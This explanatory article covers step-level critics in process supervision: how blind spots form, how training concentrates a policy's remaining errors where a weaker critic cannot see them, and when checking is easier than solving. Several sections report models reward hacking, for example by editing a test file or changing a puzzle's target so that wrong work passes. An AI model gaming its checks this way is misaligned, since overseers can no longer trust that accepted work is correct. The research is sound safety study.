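# Step-level supervision when the reasoning policy outperforms its critic

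## What are a step-level critic, a blind spot and a capability gap?

Process supervision is a method for training language models that write out their reasoning and for filtering their output. When the model solves a mathematics problem, a second model judges each step. Developers turn these judgements into a reward during training, or use them to choose among several attempts at the same problem. Outcome supervision judges only the final answer. This takes less work, but it requires a known answer and gives full credit to a solution that reaches it through faulty reasoning. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) hand-checked a sample of solutions with correct final answers from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. A substantial share had at least one faulty step, and the share was larger for harder questions.

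The model that writes the reasoning is the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and the model that judges it is the critic. The policy keeps changing during training, but the critic may not, because new labels and retraining cost money. A critic that started out better at mathematics than the policy can therefore end up judging a model that outperforms it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which argues for process supervision, acknowledges that a system that relies on a reward model can be no more reliable than that model.

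### Critics that score and critics that write

Some critics, called process reward models (PRMs), give each step of a solution a score between 0 and 1. *VersaPRM* (2025) writes this as PRM(S) ∈ [0,1]^k for a solution S = (s₁, …, s_k) with k steps. Developers build a PRM by retraining an ordinary language model to score steps. Zhang and colleagues replaced the part that predicts the next word with a small module that outputs a single number at the end of each step. Lightman and colleagues kept the word-predictor, trained it to output a label after each step, and used the probability of the label "positive" as the score. One pass over the solution produces every score, so running these critics on thousands of attempts takes little compute.

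Other critics write a critique of a step and then use it to mark the step, two stages that *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes as "think" and "judge". In the format of *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), the critic comments on step 1, marks it correct or incorrect, then moves to step 2, and stops at the first step it marks incorrect. A general chat model prompted to check somebody's work also belongs in this group, though it often gives just one verdict on the whole solution. The boundary between critics that write first and those that don't is a bit blurry. *ScalePRM* (2025) includes one critic that outputs "correct" or "incorrect" for every step with no reasoning in between, and another that writes a rationale first.

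### Where the labels come from

A critic needs examples of good and bad steps, and somebody or something has to mark them.

Lightman and colleagues paid people to label steps as positive, negative or neutral, and released about 800,000 of these labels, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. For most of the project, a labeller stopped at the first negative step. The team mostly showed labellers solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the best critic so far had rated highly. The critic must have misjudged at least one step in any such solution, so the labellers spent their time on errors that it could not yet detect.

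Sampled continuations can replace human labels for steps. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) cut a solution off after step i, had another model (the "completer") finish it eight times, and compared the eight answers with the known one. Under their hard estimate, the step counts as good if any continuation reaches the right answer; under the soft estimate, its label is the fraction that do. Both estimates measure how well the completer can reach the right answer from that point, not whether the step is correct. As *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) points out, the completer can repair a wrong step and still get the answer, and the wrong step then enters the training set labelled as correct.

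A stronger model can also mark the steps. Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter critics on labels from each of the three sources and tested them on ProcessBench, where a critic must identify the first wrong step or declare the solution correct. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. The critic trained on about 264,000 human-marked samples averaged 56.5. Training on 860,000 samples marked by a 72-billion-parameter model gave 46.5, and training on the same 860,000 with continuation labels gave 40.1. The order reversed when the same critics had to pick the best of eight attempts, although only one percentage point separated the highest score from the lowest. Only the final answer counts on that test, so a critic that tolerates bad reasoning loses little.

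### A solution with one fault

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example. Paul and Jesse each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that their sum is even. The policy is GPT-4o, and the critic is Qwen2.5-72B, a general model that writes an explanation and then a verdict.

| Step | What the policy wrote | Is it right? | What the critic did |
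|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first six primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 | Yes | Accepted it |
| 2 | 2 is even, the other five are odd | Yes | Made no separate comment |
| 3 | For an even sum, both numbers must be odd | No: 2 + 2 is even | Accepted it, remarking that a 2 makes the sum odd "if the other number is odd" |
| 4 | There are 36 possible pairs | Yes | Accepted it |
| 5 | 25 pairs give an even sum | No: 26 do | Accepted it |
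| 6 | The probability is 25/36 | No: it is 26/36, or 13/18 | Accepted it; verdict "Correct" |

The only mistake is in step 3. Steps 5 and 6 inherit the missing case but add no new mistakes, and their arithmetic is correct. The critic's comment on step 3 comes close to identifying the missing case, in which the other number is not odd, but does not mention it.

The critic was able to solve this problem. Zhou and colleagues gave it a second wrong solution, from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, which listed all the cases correctly and then contradicted itself by adding them all up to a probability of 1. The critic caught the contradiction, did the sum properly and arrived at 13/18. It therefore had the knowledge to reject GPT-4o's answer too, but nothing in that tidier solution prompted it to use that knowledge. The researchers picked this pair to illustrate a pattern, so it shows how a miss can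 happen but not how often misses occur.

Critics more generally seem to be weak at catching omissions. In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to insert several kinds of faults into correct solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B averaged 73.9 on the group of faults that includes false statements and contradictions between steps, but 60.3 on missing conditions or premises. People scored 84.3 and 81.6 respectively.

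The example contains either one wrong step or three, depending on how steps are judged. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) labels a step by whether it is valid given the steps before it, which would leave step 3 as the only error. If each claim is judged on its own, steps 5 and 6 are wrong too. Labellers who stop at the first error don't have to make this choice, but any per-step error rate depends on it. Step counts can also mislead. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), where people marked frontier models' solutions to open-ended mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72.

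### From step scores to one reward

To rank or filter whole solutions, a developer has to reduce the step scores to one number, usually the last step's score, the minimum, the mean or the product. In an invented example, a PRM gives the six steps above the scores 0.99, 0.99, x, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.85, where x depends on whether the critic partly detects the fault in step 3 or misses it.

| Rule | x = 0.40 (fault half-noticed) | x = 0.95 (fault missed) |
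|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Product | 0.29 | 0.70 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the minimum and the product reject the half-noticed fault, while the mean and the last step accept it. Every rule accepts the fault in the right-hand column, because no way of combining the scores can detect a fault that didn't lower any of them.

The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that its step is correct, their product is roughly the probability that the whole solution is correct. Lightman and colleagues used the product for that reason, though the minimum did almost as well, choosing a right answer on 77.6% of test problems against 78.2%. A critic that learned from continuations instead estimates the chance of eventual success from the current step, and Zhang and colleagues argue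 that its last score already takes in the entire solution. Their experiments supported using the last score, as did those in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024). Wang and colleagues, however, ranked solutions by the minimum with a continuation-labelled critic. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) use the last score for a critic that predicts success and the minimum for one that looks for the first error.

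In training, a developer can also skip the combining. Wang and colleagues paid the policy after every step.

### Counting what the critic misses

A critic accepts a piece of work when its verdict is "correct" or its score clears the cut-off. Its *blind spot* is the set of wrong steps or solutions that it accepts. Qwen2.5-72B's blind spot includes GPT-4o's answer to the primes problem but not Llama's answer to the same problem, so whether a wrong answer falls into a blind spot depends on its particular reasoning and not only on its topic.

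A critic's *miss rate* on a collection of work is the share of the wrong work that it accepts. The share it rejects is the *catch rate*, which Zhou and colleagues report as the true negative rate.

*Blind-spot concentration* is the share of a policy's remaining errors that lie in the blind spot. It equals the critic's miss rate on the current policy's own errors. It has a separate name because each round of training leaves the policy with a different set of errors, so the concentration can change from round to round, unlike a fixed critic's miss rate on a fixed benchmark.

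The *accepted-error rate* is the share of accepted work that is wrong. It depends on how often the policy errs in the first place. Write e for the share of the policy's solutions that are wrong, m for the critic's miss rate on them, and t for the share of right solutions that the critic accepts:

accepted-error rate = e·m / (e·m + (1 − e)·t)

A larger share of the remaining errors can be invisible to the critic without more errors getting through. The example below compares an invented policy before training with two possible outcomes after training. Each case has 1,000 solutions, and the critic accepts 90% of correct solutions throughout.

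| | Wrong | Wrong and accepted | Right and accepted | Concentration | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 400 | 100 | 540 | 25% | 15.6% |
| After, outcome A | 100 | 60 | 810 | 60% | 6.9% |
| After, outcome B | 250 | 200 | 675 | 80% | 22.9% |

The policy improves and concentration rises in both outcomes. The user of the filtered work is better off than before in outcome A, where the share of bad solutions falls by more than half, but worse off in outcome B. Concentration matters more to anyone who wants to continue training, because a critic that accepts most of the remaining errors provides little useful signal for correcting them.

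### What the capability gap compares

The *capability gap* is how much better the policy is than the critic at solving a given set of problems. Zhou and colleagues measure this ability by sampling 64 answers to each problem from every model, including the critics, and taking the share that are correct as the model's pass rate. The gap is then the policy's pass rate minus the critic's. It depends on the problems, since a policy can be far ahead of its critic on olympiad problems but level with it on school arithmetic. This measure doesn't work for a PRM that has lost its word-predictor, because it can no longer solve problems. The natural substitute is the pass rate of the model it started from.

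Two other comparisons are often confused with this one. The first is between the critic's skill at *checking* and the policy's skill at *solving*, which leads to the generator–verifier gap, the advantage that checking has over producing. Researchers usually measure that gap within a single model. The second is between parameter counts, which are a poor guide to either gap. On ProcessBench, the finished 7-billion-parameter critic of Zhang and colleagues scored 73.5, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, ten times the size, scored 61.2. Size helps when the training recipe stays the same, but not reliably. Zhang and colleagues' own 72-billion-parameter version reached 78.3, but Song and colleagues measured 60.1 for one 7-billion-parameter critic and 60.5 for its 34-billion-parameter counterpart.

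A critic can check a policy that is better at solving problems because the critic is given the solution. One problem in Lightman and colleagues' appendix is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. Their policy got it right about once in a thousand tries, since it rarely picked the useful identities in the right order. Their critic, built from the same base model, ranked a correct solution first among 1,860 candidates. Checking the solution only requires confirming one identity at a time, without the luck or insight needed to find it. The researchers say they cherry-picked the example, but it shows that a critic can recognise work its own base model almost never produces.

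The advantage goes away if the critic checks a solution by solving the problem again. Zhou and colleagues describe a case where GPT-4o, acting as critic, worked out its own answer of 1/5 to a question about swapping coloured balls, and therefore rejected a correct answer of 1/3 from Qwen2.5-3B, a far smaller model. The advantage can also go away when the steps are hard to judge separately. In the extreme case, an obfuscated argument, nobody involved can locate the faulty step.

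A blind spot does not require a capability gap either. On the primes problem, the critic had the correct answer and still accepted the policy's error. Blind spots are known to exist, but it is an open question how blind-spot concentration and the accepted-error rate change when the critic and the set of problems stay fixed and the policy improves until it solves more of them than the critic can.

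## Why does training against a critic leave the errors it cannot see?

Training against a critic makes solutions the critic accepts more common and solutions it rejects rarer. A wrong solution that the critic accepts earns the same reward as a right one, so it also becomes more common, and the errors that disappear are mostly the ones the critic catches. Blind-spot concentration therefore rises, by an amount that a short calculation gives. The same calculation shows that the accepted-error rate on any single problem doesn't change.

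### Reweighting the starting policy

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the objective is the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from where they began. For each problem, the best policy under this objective is

probability after training ∝ starting probability × exp(reward/β)

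where ∝ means "proportional to". Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use this long-known result as the baseline for their experiments. Many developers leave the penalty out, and then the formula is only a rough guide. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that the penalty affected true quality in much the same way as stopping training early, so 1/β can loosely stand for the amount of training.

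Suppose the critic gives a verdict on each solution, and the reward is 1 for accepted work and 0 for rejected work. Training then multiplies the probability of every accepted solution by exp(1/β), relative to every rejected one. Write *a* for the critic's miss rate on the starting policy's errors. Among the wrong solutions, the accepted ones now have weight a·exp(1/β) and the rejected ones have weight 1 − a, which gives

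blind-spot concentration after training = a / (a + (1 − a)·exp(−1/β))

At 1/β = 3, accepted work gains a factor of about 20. This raises a starting miss rate of 0.32 to a concentration of about 90%, and one of 0.83 to about 99%. The two miss rates were measured for a weaker and a stronger policy, respectively, as described in a later section.

The formula does not include the capability gap, so concentration rises under any critic that catches some of the policy's errors and misses others, even one that is much better at the problems than the policy.

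Selecting solutions with a critic also leaves the errors it cannot see, even without training. For example, a policy might be wrong half the time, with a critic that accepts 32% of its wrong solutions and 90% of its right ones. If a developer samples four solutions to a problem and picks an accepted one at random, using a rejected one only when the critic accepts none, about 93% of the errors that reach the user are ones the critic accepted. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports the same pattern in code and competition mathematics when a judge picks the best of several attempts and the policy is not updated.

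The accepted-error rate, by contrast, stays the same on a given problem, because training multiplies the probabilities of right and wrong accepted solutions by the same factor. Li and colleagues describe reinforcement learning at this optimum as a filter that makes accepted solutions more likely without changing the mix of right and wrong ones.

Over a whole set of problems, though, the accepted-error rate can rise under pure reweighting. In an invented example, the critic accepts 80% of a policy's solutions to an easy problem, and 5% of those are wrong. It accepts only 10% of the solutions to a hard problem, and half of those are wrong. Before training, 10% of all accepted solutions are wrong. After heavy training, the critic accepts nearly every solution to both problems, so they count equally and 27.5% of accepted solutions are wrong. The policy makes no new kind of error, and the rate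 for each problem stays the same. The pooled rate rises because the critic no longer rejects most solutions to the hard problem. In the small environment that Li and colleagues built, this effect alone would raise the pooled rate by 0.057. It also makes the 90% and 99% above approximations, because they apply the formula to miss rates averaged over many problems.

Many process reward models give graded scores, and the fixed ratio no longer holds when a developer uses those scores directly as the reward. If a flawed solution scores 0.95 and a sound one scores 0.80, reweighting multiplies the odds of the flawed one against the sound one by 1.6 at 1/β = 3 and by 20 at 1/β = 20. A critic that overrates some errors can thus make them displace correct work on the same problem, which a yes-or-no verdict can't do under pure reweighting.

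### What a more capable policy changes

Concentration happens even without a capability gap, so the gap must matter either by changing the inputs to these formulas or by violating the assumption that training only redistributes probability among solutions the policy already produced.

One of those numbers is the starting miss rate. A stronger policy's errors may be subtler from the start, as Zhou and colleagues report. Out of 1,000 remaining errors, the critic would still catch about 96 at 90% concentration and 10 at 99%, so the policy at 99% gets roughly a tenth as much corrective signal per error.

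A capable policy may also reach errors that the starting policy never made. The formula multiplies starting probabilities, so a solution with almost no starting probability stays rare unless 1/β is very large. But in practice, training proceeds in many small updates, each starting from the policy the last one produced. After several hundred updates, the policy can be sampling solutions it would almost never have written at the start, and a better reasoner can plausibly reach more of them.

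Gao and colleagues found signs of an effect beyond reweighting. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained policies against smaller models that imitated it. The score from the large model rose at first and then fell, while the score from the smaller model kept rising. Reweighting with a yes-or-no verdict would not cause the fall, because it cannot lower accuracy on a problem as long as the critic accepts right work more often than wrong work. The researchers mostly attribute the fall to outputs drifting away from the examples the reward model was trained on. But their rewards were graded, so overrated outputs that the policy already produced could also have contributed. They warn against extrapolating from their results because they did not expect their models to be powerful enough to actively manipulate a reward model.

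The remaining change helps the user, because a more capable policy makes fewer errors. If a is the miss rate and q is the share of work that is wrong, the accepted-error rate from the previous section is qa / (qa + (1 − q)t).

The table applies both formulas to a weak and a strong policy, before and after training at 1/β = 3. Only the two starting miss rates are measured. The starting values of q and t are illustrative, and the calculation treats all problems as alike.

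| | Weak, before | Weak, after | Strong, before | Strong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that is wrong (q) | 50% | 28.1% | 10% | 9.3% |
| Miss rate, or concentration (a) | 32% | 90% | 83% | 99% |
| Share of right work accepted (t) | 90% | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Accepted-error rate | 26% | 26% | 9% | 9% |

The strong policy has the higher concentration throughout, but its accepted work is still about a third as likely to be wrong. For its accepted work to be worse than the weak policy's, more than about 28% of its solutions would have to be wrong before filtering. (The similarity to the table's 28.1% is a coincidence.) The critic's miss rate is 2.6 times as high on the strong policy, so the strong policy's accepted work is less likely to be wrong if its odds of being wrong before filtering are less than 1/2.6 of the weak policy's. Whether more errors get through as policies improve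 therefore depends on whether the miss rate or the number of errors changes faster, which can't be determined from the reweighting formula.

The table also shows that the strong policy gains little from this critic. Training reduces the weak policy's error rate from 50% to 28%, but the strong policy's only from 10% to 9.3%. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theoretical preprint, measures a critic's benefit by t/a, the factor by which accepting only what the critic accepts multiplies the odds that a piece of work is right. A critic with a ratio of 1 adds nothing, and the ratio here is 2.8 for the weak policy and 1.08 for the strong one.

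Zhou derives a related limit for a language model that judges answers without a reference solution. The judge's pass rate can exceed the policy's true accuracy by at most q, the share of answers that are wrong, because only wrong answers can inflate it. A 4-billion-parameter policy had 21% accuracy on school mathematics when it answered without writing out its reasoning. After training against its own judgements, the pass rate exceeded accuracy by 0.735, close to the limit of 0.791. On a related set of problems where the policy could write out its reasoning, it started at 84% accuracy, and the excess was only 0.086, against a limit of 0.164. So when a policy rarely errs, the judge can overstate its accuracy only slightly, even if it misses every remaining error.

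### Old errors or new ones?

If training is pure reweighting, the share of accepted work that is wrong should stay constant on each problem, and the errors that survive should already appear in samples from the starting policy. Experiments from 2026 gave conflicting results on these predictions. Most of them used automatic tests or answer checkers rather than step-level critics, but a test suite also has a blind spot, which consists of the wrong programs that pass it.

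*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang of the process-reward-model study) provides the most careful evidence for reweighting. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short programming tasks, rewarding it for passing each task's original tests, about three per task. Zhang then checked the rewarded programs against a second set of roughly a hundred tests per task. Programs that failed this more thorough check made up 8.8% of the rewarded work, and their share did not grow over 400 training steps. An audit confirmed that nearly half of them were actually wrong, while the others failed for reasons such as defective tests or time-outs.

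Zhang also sampled programs from three models before training. For 9 of the 11 most persistent kinds of error, programs that passed the weak tests gave the same wrong output at least as often before training as after it. Zhang then trained two of the models in new 800-step runs, and again the share of passing programs with these errors did not grow. For one of the two, however, the experiment would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points. All the models were small, and the comparison with untrained samples was exploratory rather than preregistered.

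The training method helps explain why the errors stayed constant. The model writes eight programs for each task, and training favours those that score above the group's average. A wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a correct program that passes, so training doesn't favour either one over the other. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so all the positive signal went to programs that had failed the thorough tests. Zhang detected no growth in errors, although rewarding these programs might be expected to increase them.

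The evidence is less clear for a learned judge. Zhou kept the original judge fixed and measured its miss rate on the policy's wrong answers before and after one round of training. The miss rate rose from 65% to 89% for a 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% to 93% for an 8-billion one, and from 60% to 89% for a 14-billion one. The number of wrong answers barely changed, so this is almost purely blind-spot concentration. Zhou describes the training as manufacturing errors, but the results from choosing among untrained attempts show that selection can produce the same pattern. Simple reweighting doesn't fully fit the results, though, because under equal training pressure it would keep the three miss rates in their original order, and the 8-billion model's rate went from lowest to highest. Perhaps training changed that policy more than the others, or it found errors it hadn't made before. A sample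 of 128 problems per model can't distinguish between these explanations.

Other experiments show growth that reweighting can't explain. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and the file that tests the answer, so a model could either solve the puzzle or alter the test. Two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, and the other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then took models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, 1.2% of which contained cheating. These models started reinforcement learning with a cheating rate near zero. In two of them, the rate peaked at 80% to 90% during training, although it stayed near zero in Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size.

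As cheating took over, some models stopped producing correct solutions they had been able to find. Correct and tampered solutions both pass the test, so a filter would have kept the ratio between them. Training amplified the cheating, but the models hadn't discovered it, since the worked examples had shown them what to do. The two models that needed no examples are more likely to have discovered it. One of them changed the puzzle's target number to a value it could reach. But a rare habit already present in the untrained model would explain this equally well.

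Several other studies report heavy exploitation but don't establish where it came from. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) blocked two of three known exploits partway through training, and the policy's cheating concentrated on the third. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, exploited its tasks far more often than its sibling DeepSeek-V3. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes a search for regulatory loopholes that are absent from the historical record, which doesn't test whether they are absent from the base model's own samples.

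Li and colleagues offer a possible reconciliation. Their policy is a tiny network that multiplies single digits. There are only 64 problems and 100 possible answers, so they could compute the probability of every answer exactly. For each problem, their checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, while keeping the total number of accepted wrong answers fixed.

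At the start, about 13% of the accepted work was wrong. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training cut this share to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16%, but runs varied enough that it may not have changed. Under a more typical training method, which learns from sampled answers, the share rose by 66 percentage points. This happens because the network uses the same parameters for every problem, so accepting an answer on one problem raises its probability on all of them, and rejecting it lowers that probability. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the result no longer depended on whether problems shared a wrong answer.

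This could explain why the larger studies' results conflict. The false positives in Zhang's tests are specific to a task, while in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, altering the test file works on every puzzle. Li and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis, since nobody has measured the overlap in either setting. They also planted the wrong answers during the network's initial training, so their experiment can test whether reinforcement learning preserves or amplifies known errors, but not whether it finds new ones.

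If the mechanism carries over to step-level critics, the kind of blind spot matters as well as its size. A critic that misses scattered, unrelated faults would do limited damage, because its correct rejections elsewhere would make similar faults less common. More damage would come from a critic that consistently overlooks one kind of fault, such as the missing conditions that Song and colleagues found hard for critics to detect, because it would reward that fault on problem after problem. Fixing a consistent blind spot should therefore help more than fixing scattered ones. Li and colleagues tested this kind of difference with a checker that accepted both one shared wrong answer and unrelated wrong answers. Removing the shared answer gave true accuracy 8 points higher than removing an equal number of unrelated ones, and 38 points higher at a faster learning rate.

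### The worst-case miss rate

Every miss rate so far is an average over the errors that some particular policy made. For a policy that searches for acceptance, Aksu defines a stricter quantity, a*, as the highest probability of acceptance that any policy could achieve while producing only wrong work. If t/a* is greater than 1, the critic improves the odds of correctness by at least that factor, however the policy chooses its errors. If a* equals t, there is no such guarantee, even for a critic that performs well on ordinary mistakes.

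If a critic always gives the same verdict on the same solution, a single wrong solution in its blind spot makes a* equal to 1 on that problem, because a policy could submit that solution every time. Most learned critics with a fixed cut-off presumably behave this way. Aksu contrasts them with proof checkers, whose false acceptances stay bounded however the proof was found. For a learned critic, the practical question is therefore how close a given policy can get to a* with the search it can do, and a capability gap could matter a great deal to the answer.

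The difference between reweighting and discovery is largest when the critic catches every error that the starting policy makes. Then a = 0, and the reweighting formula gives a concentration of zero after any amount of training. But if the policy discovers one wrong solution that the critic accepts, the concentration can rise from zero to 100%. When the starting miss rate is already 0.83, the concentration has little room to rise.

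The share of accepted work that is wrong depends on the policy's error rate, q, as well as the critic's worst-case miss rate, a*. With a* = 1 and t = 0.9, the accepted-error formula gives 53% for a policy that is wrong half the time and 11% for one that is wrong a tenth of the time, roughly what the user would get with no critic. These figures hold q fixed, but training changes it. Reweighting lowers q as long as the critic accepts right work more often than wrong work. But q can rise if accepted wrong solutions are easier for the policy to produce than right ones, as happened with some of the models in *Countdown-Code* when they stopped trying to solve the puzzle. The accepted-error rate can then climb well past the policy's original error rate.

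## When can a weaker critic check a stronger reasoner?

The formulas above take the critic's miss rate as given. Once the policy outperforms the critic, that rate depends on how much of the policy's skill the critic needs to check its work. For some problems the critic needs very little, so the rate can stay low.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a search or a trick, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 works. If someone multiplies two secret 300-digit primes, no publicly known method can recover them in a practical amount of time on ordinary computers, but a laptop can check a proposed pair in a fraction of a second.

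A critic can confirm that an answer to a linear optimisation problem is the best one without comparing it with every alternative. Suppose the task is to make x + y as large as possible while 2x + y ≤ 4 and x + 2y ≤ 5, and the policy answers x = 1, y = 2, for a total of 3. Adding the two constraints gives 3x + 3y ≤ 9, so x + y cannot exceed 3 and the answer is optimal. The multiples of the constraints that prove this bound are called a dual certificate. Every linear problem that has a best answer has such a certificate, and a critic can check it with arithmetic even when finding it took a long computation.

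A weaker critic can check a stronger reasoner in most of mathematics if the proofs are written formally. Each line of a formal proof must follow from earlier lines by a rule from a short list, so a small program can check a proof it could never have found.

A critic that can check each step also greatly reduces search. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy case in which a generator writes D random binary digits and only the string of all zeros counts as a success. If the critic judges only finished strings, the generator must write 2^D × D digits on average. If a perfect critic judges each digit as it appears, the average falls to 2D. For D = 20, that is about 21 million digits against 40. The generator in this example has no information about the task, so the critic alone determines which digits are kept.

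### What a step must be like

The critic in these examples needs steps that are local, explicit, and based only on facts and rules it has learned. A step is local if the critic can judge it from the problem and the lines before it, and explicit if the reason for the inference is written down. The critic can check a solution written this way without being told how anyone found the answer, even if it would rarely or never have produced the solution itself, as in the tan 100° example.

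Ordinary mathematical writing often fails to meet these conditions. One problem is omitted cases. In the primes example, the critic accepted a list of cases that left out 2 + 2. To notice such a gap, the critic has to come up with the missing case, which is closer to producing reasoning than to checking it. The policy can sometimes remove this difficulty by organising the list so that it is obviously complete, as with "both odd, both even, or one of each".

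A critic can also miss a misapplied theorem because it fails to recall the theorem's conditions. As x approaches 0, the fraction (x + 1)/(x + 2) approaches 1/2. L'Hôpital's rule replaces the top and bottom of a fraction with their derivatives, which here gives 1/1, or 1. The rule doesn't apply, since it requires the top and bottom both to approach zero or both to grow without limit. A critic that fails to recall this requirement would find no error, because the derivatives are correct. If the policy had to state that the fraction meets the requirement, the step would include a plainly false claim about x + 1 and x + 2.

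A step is hardest to check when checking it takes the same insight as producing it. Botta and colleagues discuss the knapsack problem, where the task is to pick numbers from a list that add up to a given target. Anyone can check a finished selection by adding it up, but their step-level critic has to determine whether a partial selection can still be completed, which means solving the rest of the problem. The steps are therefore harder to check than the final answer, the reverse of what people hope for when they use process supervision. A critic could instead judge only whether each step is valid, but then it would also accept true statements that don't help solve the problem.

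A more capable policy probably writes more of these difficult steps, since it can compress several inferences into one line and use theorems the critic has rarely seen. It could also write out every condition and case if training rewarded that. How well a weaker critic can check the steps therefore depends on how the policy writes as well as how well it reasons.

### Defining the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the intuition that checking is easier into a measurable quantity. (This is not the Song of *PRMBENCH*.) Let J(f) be the accuracy of a generator f. A verifier g scores f's answers, and the researchers reweight or filter the answers by those scores. Then

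gap(f, g) = J(f after filtering by g) − J(f)

When f and g are the same model, gap(f, g) is the usual generator–verifier gap. The capability gap, J(f) − J(g), is then zero, but the generator–verifier gap can still be positive. A weaker critic is one for which the capability gap is positive, and it is useful when gap(f, g) is also positive.

For a critic that accepts or rejects, the gap on a single problem equals the policy's error rate minus the accepted-error rate. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides this difference by the policy's error rate to give the share of the error rate that filtering removes.

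The two versions can move in opposite directions. The table uses the illustrative error rates and the two measured miss rates from the previous section. It adds a middle row in which the strong policy's errors are no harder to catch than the weak one's. In every row, the critic accepts 90% of right answers.

| | Error rate | Miss rate | Accepted-error rate | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
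| Weak policy | 50% | 32% | 26.2% | 23.8 points | 48% |
| Strong policy, errors equally visible | 10% | 32% | 3.8% | 6.2 points | 62% |
| Strong policy, errors harder to see | 10% | 83% | 9.3% | 0.7 points | 7% |

The absolute gap falls for both strong policies because they make fewer errors for the critic to remove. Only the relative gap distinguishes the critic that still works well from the one that has almost stopped working. The accepted-error rates show that a shrinking gap doesn't mean more errors get through.

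### What the measurements found

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), one of the earliest measurements, compares how well a model generates answers with two checking abilities, telling good answers from bad ones and writing critiques that point out a flaw to a person. On a summarisation task, larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their own summaries were also harder to criticise. Human labellers found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the worst models' outputs and in over 30% of the best models'. As models grew, their critiquing improved faster than their summaries became harder to criticise, though the researchers saw no strong reason to treat this as a fundamental trend and did not know whether it would hold under reinforcement learning.

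The gap between discrimination and critique also showed no sign of closing as models got larger. A model could apparently detect problems that it didn't put into words. This matters for a weak supervisor, who can check a stated flaw but has to take an unexplained low score on trust. In a separate experiment, people looked for flaws that other people had deliberately hidden in summaries. They found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when shown eight model-written critiques. Critiques can therefore help people find flaws they would otherwise miss, though people in this experiment still missed more than half.

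Song and colleagues measured the gap in mathematics with base models from several families, sampling 128 answers per question. Under nearly every checking method, the smallest models had no positive gap, even though they solved a fair number of problems. When models explained their verdicts before giving a score, the relative gap grew with the computation spent on pretraining. Qwen-2-72B gained at most 2.5 points from any one method, but 3.7 when an answer had to pass all three, presumably because the methods missed partly different errors.

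They then paired different models as generator and verifier. The gap grew with stronger verifiers and shrank with stronger generators, and the researchers warn that it is not guaranteed to be positive when a small model checks a large one. They attribute the decline to errors that are harder to detect, but they measured the absolute gap, which would shrink even if the errors stayed equally easy to detect, as the table shows. The result is consistent with stronger policies making subtler mistakes, but confirming that requires the miss rates.

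A model can fail at a check that is easy in principle, as sudoku shows. Solving large sudoku grids is computationally hard, but checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated numbers. On 4-by-4 puzzles, Qwen-2-72B solved 8.8% alone, and filtering its answers by its own judgments added 17 points. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing from filtering. Song and colleagues suggest that pretraining data contains plenty of checked mathematics but little checked sudoku. If so, a critic needs training on the specific kind of check, even a simple one.

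Repeated training on filtered answers also shrank the gap, which fell almost to zero within two or three rounds in models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. This result resembles blind-spot concentration, but it doesn't test a fixed critic, because the critic and policy were the same model and changed together. DeepSeek put extra computation into verification to keep the gap open for DeepSeekMath-V2, its 2025 mathematics model.

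### Facts, and cases where generation is ahead

Trivia questions seem to leave little room for a gap, since a model that doesn't know a fact can hardly confirm it. Song and colleagues found gaps below one percentage point on the factual questions in Natural Questions, including for a model that answered 41% correctly. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, got a different result when they taught models invented facts and tested them throughout training. In four model families, the models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to other material, they also lost the ability to produce the fact sooner than the ability to recognise it.

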